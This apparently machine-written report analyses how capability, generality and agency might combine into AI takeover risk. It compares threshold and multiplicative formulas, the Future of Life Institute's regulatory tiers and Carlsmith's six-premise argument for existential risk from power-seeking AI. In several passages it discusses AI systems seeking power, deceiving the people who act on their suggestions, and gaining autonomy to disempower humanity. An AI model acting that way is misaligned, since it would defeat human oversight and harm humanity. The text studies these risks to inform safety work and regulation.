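# Threshold and multiplicative models of how generality, capability and agency combine into AI risk

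## Generality, capability and agency, and the rules for combining them

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often attribute them to systems that combine capability, generality and agency. A program that plays chess better than any human lacks generality, so it can do little else. A chatbot with shallow knowledge of many subjects may not be capable enough to threaten anyone, and a program that answers a question and then stops lacks the agency to pursue a longer-term goal. One proposal is therefore to build AI that lacks at least one of the three properties, in order to keep most of the benefits with little of the danger.

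The merit of that proposal depends on how the properties combine, but writers who rely on it often don't say how. An AI system with a little agency might be a little dangerous, as dangerous as one with a lot, or not dangerous at all. Each possibility corresponds to a simple formula, and the formulas give very different results for the same system.

### The three properties

Capability, which some authors call intelligence, is how well a system performs the tasks it can attempt. Generality is how wide a range of tasks and domains it can handle. Agency is the degree to which it pursues goals through its own choices and actions.

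*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, illustrates capability, generality and agency with a familiar system for each. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is highly capable but extremely narrow, and it decides only where to place the next stone. A small language model is general because it can produce text on almost any subject, but much of that text is poor and the model does nothing until someone prompts it. An automated bidder in an online auction has agency because it decides when and how much to bid without anyone approving each bid, but its calculations are simple and it can't do anything else.

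Strictly, the bidder illustrates autonomy, which means acting without human direction or approval at each step. Aguirre uses this property, which Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* defines as independence of action. Other writers mean goal-directedness, which is choosing outputs because of the outcomes they are likely to bring about. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats both as parts of agency and adds three more: efficacy (affecting the world without a go-between), long-term planning, and acting for reasons. A system can have some of these parts without others. For example, a robot that picks its movements at random needs no one to steer it but has no goals. So "remove agency" can mean several different engineering tasks, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

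A system also has affordances, which are the actions open to it given its tools, permissions and network access. An engineer who gives a language model a web browser and a payment card changes what it can do in the world without making the model cleverer.

### AI takeover and other kinds of harm

AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting power over humanity through their own actions. This is close to the definition the philosopher Adam Bales adopts in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), where AI systems seize power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. The standard story of how takeover could happen draws on the properties above. In the version given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), future AI systems could outsmart humans, many would act towards goals, and those whose goals conflict with human interests might prefer a world they fully control.

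The words "through their own actions" limit takeover to cases in which the AI itself takes power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts two catastrophes involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the first, which is a takeover, the AGI has goals of its own and disempowers everyone. In the second, which is not, the AGI faithfully pursues human goals, and the few humans who control it hold more power than anyone could safely have.

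The word "lasting" also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it, from disasters that people recover from. On their account, permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone and could even coexist with material prosperity.

Some cases fit the definition less clearly. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joseph Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers of power to AI as loss of control, though he notes that they make it easier for an AI to go rogue later. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes an abstract by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues that describes a slower process, in which machines outcompete people at work, decision-making and art, and human influence declines without any coordinated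 bid for power. The result may look much like a takeover, but it is a borderline case at best because it comes mostly from choices that people and institutions make.

AI can cause many harms besides takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) covers biological and cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge, alongside misalignment. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs a capable system but has no use for one with its own plans. Removing agency may therefore greatly reduce the risk of takeover while doing almost nothing to prevent this kind of misuse. From here on, "risk" means takeover risk unless otherwise stated.

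### Two questions that often get merged

Calling an AI "non-agentic" or "narrow" presupposes answers to two questions. The first is whether agency or generality is something a system either has or lacks, or something that comes in degrees. The second is whether a system that lacks it entirely poses no risk or only less risk.

The evidence fairly strongly favors the view that generality, capability and agency come in degrees, and existing AI products seem to support it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) write that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". They use scales from 0 to 5 for generality, autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of a system's goals.

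A yes-or-no treatment can still be useful. The risk of a car crash rises smoothly with a driver's blood alcohol level, but the law sets a limit because police officers need one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith similarly picks out systems with properties that would make their power-seeking worth taking seriously. Such a cutoff is convenient, but it doesn't guarantee that systems below it are safe.

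*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) treats the components of agency as matters of degree and also holds that eliminating any one of them would deal with most loss-of-control risk. These claims are consistent because treating a component as a matter of degree leaves open what happens when it is absent. A fire, for example, can be larger or smaller but still needs oxygen to burn.

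Dung gives reasons for answering the zero question differently for different parts of agency. Goal-directedness looks necessary, because behaviour that aims at nothing will not systematically aim at power. Autonomy and efficacy look important but not necessary. If a system depends on people to start it and carry out its suggestions, they can stop helping once they notice something wrong. But they may not notice, the system could deceive them, or it could find ways to become more autonomous and efficacious over time. The absence of autonomy therefore lowers the risk but leaves some residual risk.

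Another problem is that these properties may rarely be exactly zero in practice. Dung sets a low bar for minimal goal-directedness, which even bacteria and chess programs meet. Large language models meet it too, because attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately helps an observer predict what they do. On the scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose, a system with zero generality cannot perform a task in any domain, so it would be useless. A program that has mastered a single game is at level one. Engineers who try to remove a property will therefore usually only lower it, and a guarantee that holds only at exactly zero may cover hardly any system that someone would want to build.

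Crossing the two questions gives four positions.

| | Risk is zero when one property is absent | Some risk remains when one property is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Each property is present or absent** | Threshold rule | Counting rule |
| **Each property has a degree** | Multiplicative rule, minimum rule | Graded rule with residual risk |

The multiplicative rule belongs in the left-hand column because the product is zero whenever any one factor is zero, however large the others are. People who call risk "multiplicative" often intend a softer claim than the threshold rule, namely that weakening a property shrinks the risk without eliminating it. That holds only while every factor is above zero. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point against multiplying all their risk factors together, and they ask for a specific justification for each pathway before anyone accepts doing so. Their own illustrative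 formula, a logistic curve, never reaches zero. Anyone who wants a product model in which risk shrinks but never disappears has to add that condition separately.

### The rules in numbers

Let *c*, *g* and *a* be the degrees of capability, generality and agency, each between 0 and 1. Let *R* be a risk score, also between 0 and 1, and let *t* be the cutoff at which a property counts as present. The simplest version of each rule is then:

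- Threshold rule: *R* = 1 if *c*, *g* and *a* are all at least *t*, and *R* = 0 otherwise.
- Counting rule: *R* = *n*/3, where *n* is the number of properties that reach *t*.
- Multiplicative rule: *R* = *c* × *g* × *a*.
- Minimum rule: *R* = min(*c*, *g*, *a*), the lowest of the three.
- Graded rule with residual risk from missing agency: *R* = *c* × *g* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*].

In the last formula, *r* is the share of the risk that remains when agency falls from 1 to 0. Setting *r* = 0 gives the plain product again. One could add similar terms for capability and generality.

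Suppose a system is very capable, very general and barely agentic, with degrees 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The cutoff is 0.5, and *r* is set to 0.2 only for illustration. The table gives the system's score before and after various reductions.

| Rule | As built (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Capability halved | Agency halved | All three halved | Agency zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
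| Counting | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Multiplicative | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Graded with residual | 0.227 | 0.113 | 0.194 | 0.049 | 0.162 |

Halving generality alone has the same effect as halving capability alone, since the two start out equal.

Reading along the rows shows how the choice of rule affects where a developer should spend a limited safety budget. Under the multiplicative rule, halving any one property halves the score, and halving all three cuts it to an eighth, so the developer should work on whichever is cheapest to reduce. Under the minimum rule, reducing capability doesn't lower the score until capability falls below 0.1, because agency already sets the score at that level. Under the threshold rule, further precautions are pointless because the system already counts as safe. Under the graded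 rule with residual risk, cutting agency from 0.1 to 0 lowers the score by less than a third, and the developer would do better to halve capability.

The rules also differ in how much warning they give. If a new version of the system has agency of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the product and the minimum both double. The threshold score stays at 0 and the count stays at two, so an assessor who relies on a cutoff sees no change until agency reaches 0.5, when the threshold score jumps to 1.

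Graded rules have the disadvantage of needing better measurements. To apply a cutoff, an assessor only has to know which side of it a system falls on. The minimum rule requires the assessor to compare degrees of different properties, for example by judging that 0.4 of generality is less than 0.5 of agency. Multiplication requires a scale on which zero means none and twice the number means twice as much. Ranked levels don't provide such a scale, and nobody has shown that autonomy at level four is double autonomy at level two, so multiplying such levels together gives a number with no clear meaning.

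### How uncertainty about thresholds produces the other rules

There is no obvious reason yet to multiply the scores rather than, say, average them. Uncertainty gives one reason to multiply. The derivation below is original to this report.

Under the threshold rule, takeover becomes possible once a system reaches minimum levels of capability, generality and agency, and is impossible if the system falls short on any of them. Nobody knows what these levels, *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃, are, but suppose that each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that a system with capability *c* has reached *T*₁ is then *c*, because a system at 0.9, for example, has passed nine tenths of the values *T*₁ could take. Likewise, a system with generality *g* has reached *T*₂ with probability *g*, and one with agency *a* has reached *T*₃ with probability *a*.

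If the three thresholds are independent, so that learning one would reveal nothing about the others, the probabilities multiply:

P(all three passed) = P(*T*₁ ≤ *c*) × P(*T*₂ ≤ *g*) × P(*T*₃ ≤ *a*) = *c* × *g* × *a*.

That is the multiplicative rule. Now suppose instead that a single unknown threshold *T* applies to all three properties. The system passes on every count only if *T* lies below the lowest of its degrees, so

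P(all three passed) = P(*T* ≤ min(*c*, *g*, *a*)) = min(*c*, *g*, *a*).

Under the minimum rule, generality, capability and agency share one threshold, and the chance that a system has crossed into danger equals its lowest score. For the example system, that chance is 10 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent if the thresholds are independent. The gap is much wider for a system that scores 0.5 on every property, where the chance is 50 per cent with a shared threshold and 12.5 per cent with independent ones.

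A person can therefore believe in a strict threshold and still multiply degrees, because the product can represent uncertainty about where danger starts rather than degrees of danger. These two interpretations give different results when there are many copies of a system, such as a hundred identical ones that each score 0.081. If the score reflects unknown thresholds, which are the same for every copy, then all hundred are dangerous or none is, and the chance that any is dangerous remains 8.1 per cent. If each copy instead has an independent 8.1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is above 99.9 per cent.

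The derivation makes several assumptions, some of them doubtful. It assumes that the degrees are known exactly, and that each threshold stays fixed whatever the levels of the other properties, so enormous capability cannot make up for modest agency. It also assumes that the thresholds are independent, which is probably wrong. If human institutions are fragile, low levels of all three properties might be enough, so the thresholds would tend to be low together or high together. The probability would then fall between the product and the minimum. With no assumption about how the thresholds are related, the probability cannot exceed the minimum, and it can be as low as *c* + *g* + *a* − 2, or zero if that sum is negative.

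The assumption of an even spread between 0 and 1 matters more. Suppose someone has reason to think that the agency threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. A system with agency of 0.1 then has an even chance of being past the threshold, and the probability for the example system rises from 8.1 per cent to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 40.5 per cent. The system is the same, but its low agency is much less reassuring because the threshold may be even lower.

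An even spread also gives zero probability to the possibility that takeover requires no agency. If we instead assign it a probability *r* and spread the remainder evenly, the chance that the system has passed the agency threshold becomes *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*. Multiplying this by *c* and *g* gives the graded rule with residual risk. The *r* of 0.2 in the worked example would then represent a one-in-five chance that a sufficiently capable and general system could take over without any agency. How large *r* should be depends on which part of agency the engineers remove. If Dung is right, *r* should be close to zero when they remove goal-directedness and noticeably higher when they remove autonomy.

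## The Future of Life Institute's tiers: counting how many properties are strong

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes regulating AI with a version of the counting rule. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, wants regulators to count how many of three properties a system has "to high degree": autonomy, generality and intelligence. The count would determine which safety standards the developer must meet. The Institute uses "intelligence" to mean capability. It counts only one part of agency, autonomy, so a system's goals don't affect its score.

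The Institute takes "AGI" to mean "autonomous general intelligence". Only humans now combine high levels of all three properties, so a machine that also combined them could replace people, in their jobs and as a species. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls this three-way overlap the triple intersection and says the most acute risks lie there. He co-founded the Institute but presents the essay as his own opinion, and its appendix has a slightly different version of the tiers.

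### What counts as strong

The Institute defines a strong degree of each property and gives examples on both sides of the line.

| Property | A system is strong if it can | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight | Self-driving cars, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
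| Generality | serve a wide range of uses, do tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
| Capability | match human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

GPT-4 and o3 are OpenAI language models, and o3 reasons at length before it answers. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. MuZero, also from DeepMind, learns to play board games and video games without being given the rules.

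Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy is wider because it also covers a system that "can easily be made to" act without much oversight. A chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy as built, but a programmer can put it in a loop that executes the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it. The chatbot is weak in autonomy under the Institute's wording until someone builds that loop, but it may be strong from the start under Aguirre's. His wording seems better for a regulator, because adding affordances to a finished model takes little work and no agency can reassess a model each time a customer does so.

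The wider definition also makes it harder for a developer to stay out of the top tiers. Aguirre warns that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. He suggests training "myopic" models that plan poorly, or question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Programmers had already built such loops around language models, but both versions of the tiers still list GPT-4 as weak in autonomy, presumably because it was too unreliable at long tasks.

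### The five tiers

The number of strong properties determines Tiers 0 to 3. The requirements below are the Institute's.

| Risk Tier | Trigger | To train the system | To deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | One strong property | No requirement | National authorities audit its safety, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| 2 | Two strong properties | The developer registers with a national authority | Authorities approve a company assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
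| 3 | Three strong properties | An authority approves the safety and security plan in advance | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability, cybersecurity, resistance to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s in use | Ban, until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

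The developer must provide stronger evidence of safety at each step from Tier 1 to Tier 3. At Tier 1, an auditor's judgement is enough. At Tier 2, the developer must quantify the risk, which the Institute compares to the requirement that American nuclear power companies show the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. Tier 3 requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, to show that the system will never resist being turned off. Aguirre asks for somewhat less at Tier 3 and would accept a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, if it guarantees that the risk stays below an authorized level.

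Tier 4 depends on computing power alone. A weather model with no generality or autonomy would fall under the ban if its training used more than 10²⁷ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The Institute needs a trigger like this because the count of strong properties stops at three, so a system that matches human experts gets the same score as one that far surpasses them. Aguirre wants to cap computing power mainly to prevent the second kind, superintelligence.

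The cap on speed is well above what ordinary chatbots need. Aguirre estimates that a language model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to produce text as fast as a person. But he estimates that o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP/s to solve a set of abstract puzzles at human speed, because it reasoned at such length about each one. By his figures, that is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working on one system.

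### From AlphaFold to the agents of 2026

The Institute puts AlphaFold in Tier 1 because only one of its properties is strong. It is better than any human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, is also in Tier 1, because it could attempt almost any task involving text but was inaccurate and reasoned poorly. The Institute puts o3 in Tier 2 because it is as general as its predecessors and can answer PhD-level science questions.

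By the same definitions, a leading AI agent of late 2026 belongs in Tier 3. One example is a language model that writes and runs software with access to a computer and the web. It is strong in generality if GPT-4 was, and strong in capability if o3 was, because public models have improved since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and development. The agent can also write a program, run it, read the errors and try again without anyone approving each step. The Institute sets no success rate and counts trading bots as strongly autonomous, so the agent can qualify as strongly autonomous even if it still fails at long tasks and acts on software rather than on the physical world.

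The developer of such an agent would have to prove mathematically that people can control it. Nobody knows how to do that for a large neural network. Aguirre writes that engineers can verify simple properties of short programs, and he and the Institute hope that AI will extend the method to much larger ones. Until that happens, Tier 3 would in practice keep the leading agents off the market.

The Institute might welcome this, since it says nobody knows how to control AGI. But the Tier 3 threshold is well below what Aguirre calls full AGI, which would do essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as the top experts. An agent can be strong in all three properties and still fail at many things a competent office worker does. One can defend the low threshold as a safety margin, but it covers products that companies already sell.

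### Binary inputs, graded safeguards

The Institute acknowledges that systems have the three properties "in different measures". It reduces each to a yes or a no only to assign a tier, and the safeguards increase with the number of strong properties. It still assumes that a system with one or two strong properties poses some risk, since it asks the developer of a Tier 2 system for a numerical limit on the chance of major harm.

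Aguirre writes that systems with two of the properties have wider uses but carry higher risk and will take major effort to manage. He adds that an AI tool is not inherently unsafe, like a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, but that this doesn't make it inherently safe. The comparison also shows that he is concerned with more than takeover. He and the Institute design the tiers to limit all major harm, including harm from people who misuse a system that does exactly what they ask.

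The Institute doesn't say how much riskier each tier is than the one below. The formula *R* = *n*/3 makes every step equal, but the Institute says Tier 2 has significantly greater potential for harm than Tier 1 and calls Tier 3 "much more risky". This suggests the third property adds more risk than the first, which would put the proposal somewhere between the counting rule and the threshold rule.

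Aguirre's liability proposal is closer to the threshold rule. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers weren't at fault, and in the worst cases executives could face criminal penalties. A developer could escape these rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, any one of which would be enough. It would still be liable for harm caused by its own negligence, so Aguirre isn't treating the risk as zero. The difference between his two schemes makes sense, because he wants the liability rules to deter companies from building full AGI at all, and the tiers to manage whatever they do build.

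His account of "Tool AI" has a similar structure. Most of his examples lack a property or have it only to a moderate degree: intelligent question-answering systems that take no action, superhuman systems with a narrow purpose, and general systems that are no better than humans. But he also includes powerful general systems if people make the important decisions and there are guarantees on what the system can do by itself. He uses "guarantee" to mean a probability of failure together with a reason to believe it. Under the Institute's definition, a system is Tool AI if people can control it with the degree of assurance that its tier requires, whether or not it lacks a property. A Tier 3 system with the necessary proof would therefore qualify, and a Tier 1 system that failed its audit would not. On both accounts, removing a property makes a system easier to control, but people still need to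 control it.

### Where the count misleads

The tiers give all three properties the same weight, which is hard to justify. A developer could move an agent from Tier 3 to Tier 2 by limiting it to answering questions, by keeping it general and autonomous but making it worse than experts at everything, or by making it narrow, perhaps a superhuman hacker that works without supervision. Regulators would apply the same requirements to all three agents, but the unsupervised hacker looks much more useful for seizing power than the general agent that is worse than experts.

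Aguirre recognizes the problem in at least one case. In a note to the essay, he says that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, though the count would put it in Tier 1 with GPT-3. An exception for virology is sensible, but regulators would then need similar exceptions for other dangerous subjects, and the exceptions might end up mattering more than the count.

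Two systems in the same tier can be very different. The Institute lists MuZero, a program that plays games, as strong in both generality and capability, which puts it in Tier 2 alongside o3. MuZero might also reach Tier 3, because a game of Go is a task with many steps and MuZero needs no oversight to finish one. Aguirre's version of the autonomy definition probably keeps it out of Tier 3 by including the words "real-world relevant", a qualification that the Institute's version doesn't apply to many-step tasks.

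A small improvement can also move a system up a whole tier. Aguirre reports scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions on which human experts average 70 per cent. GPT-4o scored 56 per cent, o1 scored 78 and o3 scored 88. If regulators used the expert average as their cutoff for capability, a general but passive model that scored 69 per cent would need the same audit as GPT-3. If it scored 71 per cent, its developer would have to register before training and quantify the risk of major harm. The much larger improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 doesn't change the tier, because neither model reaches expert level.

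An improvement that moves a system up a tier can also make it safer. A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow, so it belongs in Tier 1 if it drives slightly worse than an expert. Once it drives as well as an expert, it is strong in both autonomy and capability and moves to Tier 2. It then faces stricter rules, although it will probably kill fewer people.

### Crisp lines and computing power

The usual defence of cutoffs is that law needs them. A company must know which rules apply before it spends heavily on training, and a regulator must be able to show in court that the company broke them. Governments that sign a treaty need a way to check on each other. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, applies this argument mainly to prohibitions, where he wants definitions as crisp as possible and enforcement that is practical. He expects managing powerful general systems to involve many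 grey areas, and there he relies on strong institutions.

Regulators could instead define tiers by expected harm, as *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) does. Expected harm is closer to what regulators care about, but estimating it is harder than answering three yes-or-no questions, because they must judge how likely and how severe various disasters are, often for systems unlike any that came before.

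But a yes-or-no question can still be vague. The Institute's definitions contain phrases like "significant human oversight" and "a broad range of tasks", and two honest assessors could disagree about whether a coding agent is strongly autonomous if its user glances at its work every hour. So the need for clear lines supports having cutoffs, but it doesn't support these particular cutoffs until someone specifies how to test whether a system meets them.

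The Tier 4 trigger is much more precise, because regulators can count arithmetic operations. Aguirre points out that AI chips are scarce, that only a few companies make them, and that manufacturers could build in security features that certify how much computation went into a model. But for now, governments mostly have to trust what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify those reports.

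A precise threshold can still be in the wrong place, and there is little agreement about the right one. EU law sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York use 10²⁶ (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals to ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Aguirre's limit, 10²⁷, is at the permissive end. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of what would trigger Tier 4.

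Recent evidence suggests that the Tier 4 cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is too high to catch many of the most capable models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as attributing much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish warns that a threshold of 10²⁶ would by itself miss some capable models, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the biggest Claude models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that one planned for 2027 might exceed 10²⁷.

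Anthropic's figures also suggest a problem with Aguirre's liability scheme. He offers a further exemption to models below a computing threshold, which he would set at least ten times lower than the caps. If regulators chose the highest value he allows, 10²⁶ FLOP, most of the 2026 Claude models could qualify on training compute even if they were strong in all three properties. Aguirre counts compute more strictly than usual, including the training of any larger model that supplied data for a smaller one, so some of them might not qualify. Even so, a much lower threshold would be safer.

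Aguirre himself calls computing power a "somewhat blunt tool", a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He cites a study that found that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at the same rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only 10²⁶ in two and a half years. He would therefore let an international agency lower the cap over time. The agency would have to do so repeatedly, and each reduction would bring more companies and more ordinary hardware under its control.

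Developers can also replace training with computation during use. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training may take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each problem. Existing legal thresholds don't count computation during use. The Institute improves on them by capping the speed of that computation, but a system running on 10,000 H100 chips would stay far below the cap and could still do a great deal of reasoning.

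Computing power is therefore more useful for deciding which systems to inspect than for deciding which are dangerous. Aguirre's plan includes a lower threshold that would serve this purpose, requiring developers to report the computation used for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators could examine those models and assign them to tiers by their properties. They would still need a way to find dangerous systems below the threshold, such as a small model trained to design viruses.

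## Carlsmith's argument: multiplying the probabilities of separate premises

The Future of Life Institute's tiers rank systems but don't estimate how likely a disaster is. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to do so in 2021. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he split the case for worry into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. His result was about a 5 per cent chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe, the destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070.

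### The three properties

Carlsmith is concerned with what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
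- **Strategic awareness.** That model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Carlsmith doesn't list generality as a separate requirement. Strategic awareness requires some generality, because a system needs broad knowledge to see how more computing power would help it or how people might switch it off. But the system doesn't need to be good at a broad range of tasks. Autonomy isn't required either, since a system that can only answer questions may still choose its answers to promote an objective. Agentic planning is therefore close to goal-directedness. AlphaGo is capable of agentic planning but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

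Carlsmith accepts that strategic awareness and planning come in degrees. He still uses cutoffs, and sets the capability cutoff low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

All three properties are part of the first premise, and Carlsmith's argument needs all of them. He expects AI systems to seek power mainly because it would help them achieve something else. A system without objectives has nothing to achieve, and one without strategic awareness wouldn't recognize how power could help. Without advanced capability, its attempts wouldn't be very worrying. So he uses something like the threshold rule for this route to catastrophe.

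Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks capability works like a threshold. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he argues that an AI that is 90 per cent of the way to designing a working nanomachine can't build one with 90 per cent of the impact. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and took years of improvement to cross the Atlantic. He was more persuaded by Soares's example that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours by six-year-olds can't. If Soares is right, a modest cut in capability could remove most of the danger from a system just above the threshold but almost none from a system far above it.

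### The six premises

The table gives the probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Each assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
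| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 20 per cent chance that the second premise is false mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do the work without planning strategically. On the fourth premise, Carlsmith expects smaller failures to serve as warnings but doubts that every developer will heed them. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and so far less severe than the end of human control.

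Carlsmith considers these numbers tentative. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. That estimate has no deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

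The first two premises look much more likely now than they did in 2021, because companies already sell agents that carry out long software tasks, and are competing to make them more capable. If both premises were certain and the other four figures stayed the same, including the one for the difficulty of alignment, the product would almost double, to about 10 per cent.

### Probabilities and degrees

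In the multiplicative rule, *c* × *g* × *a*, each factor describes a system. An agency score of 0.5, for example, places a system halfway up a scale. Carlsmith's 65 per cent is instead his confidence that it will be feasible to build APS systems by 2070, a claim that will turn out to be either true or false.

Degrees and probabilities also change for different reasons. An engineer can lower a system's agency by redesigning it. Carlsmith would revise his 65 per cent estimate if he learned something new about the pace of progress, even if every existing system stayed the same. A degree can equal a probability when nobody knows where the danger thresholds lie, as in the derivation above, but only under extra assumptions that Carlsmith doesn't make.

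His multiplication relies on the chain rule of probability:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The vertical bar means "given". The premises don't have to be independent for the rule to hold, but each probability must assume that the earlier premises are true. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the premises without those conditions. That does no harm when he disputes them one at a time, but it would be a mistake to leave the conditions out when multiplying the probabilities.

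Assuming that APS systems are feasible and in demand, Carlsmith gives a 40 per cent chance that alignment is much harder than misalignment, and a 65 per cent chance of trillion-dollar failures if it is. If the chance of such failures were otherwise 10 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, their overall chance would be 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 32 per cent. A forecaster who mistakenly multiplied 40 per cent by this overall chance would get 13 per cent for the two premises together, half the correct figure of 26 per cent (0.4 × 0.65).

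The same example shows why Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound. Of the 32 per cent, 6 points come from worlds where the third premise is false and the failures happen anyway, and multiplying the probabilities of the premises leaves those worlds out.

### What removing a property does

Suppose a company builds a very capable system that understands the world well but has no objectives and makes no plans. It isn't an APS system, so Carlsmith's argument gives no reason to expect it to seek power. If the first premise were that this particular system has all three properties, its probability would be close to zero, and so would the product. The probability might not be exactly zero, because planning could emerge as a by-product of making a system more sophisticated, without the company noticing.

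But Carlsmith's premises are about the world as a whole. Premise 1 is true if anyone can build APS systems, so one company's restraint doesn't make it false. Suppose twenty developers could build one, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is then 88 per cent. If ten of them give up agentic planning, it falls only to 65 per cent. The real effect could be smaller, if the other ten become more likely to build one, or larger, if some of them follow the example of restraint.

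A safer design could still reduce the risk from other people's systems. If AI without agentic planning were almost as useful, the incentives in premise 2 would weaken, and halving that premise's probability would halve the total. Carlsmith also expects non-APS systems to help people manage the dangerous ones, which would lower the probabilities of the later premises. Without these effects, someone would have to stop the developers who keep building dangerous systems. In his 2025 post about joining Anthropic, Carlsmith writes that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else may do it anyway. He supports coordination and enforcement to prevent anyone from building it until people understand much better how to make it safe.

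Even a probability of zero for the first premise would rule out only this route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's total excludes cases where AI gives power to the wrong people, and people might also supply the agency that a system lacks.

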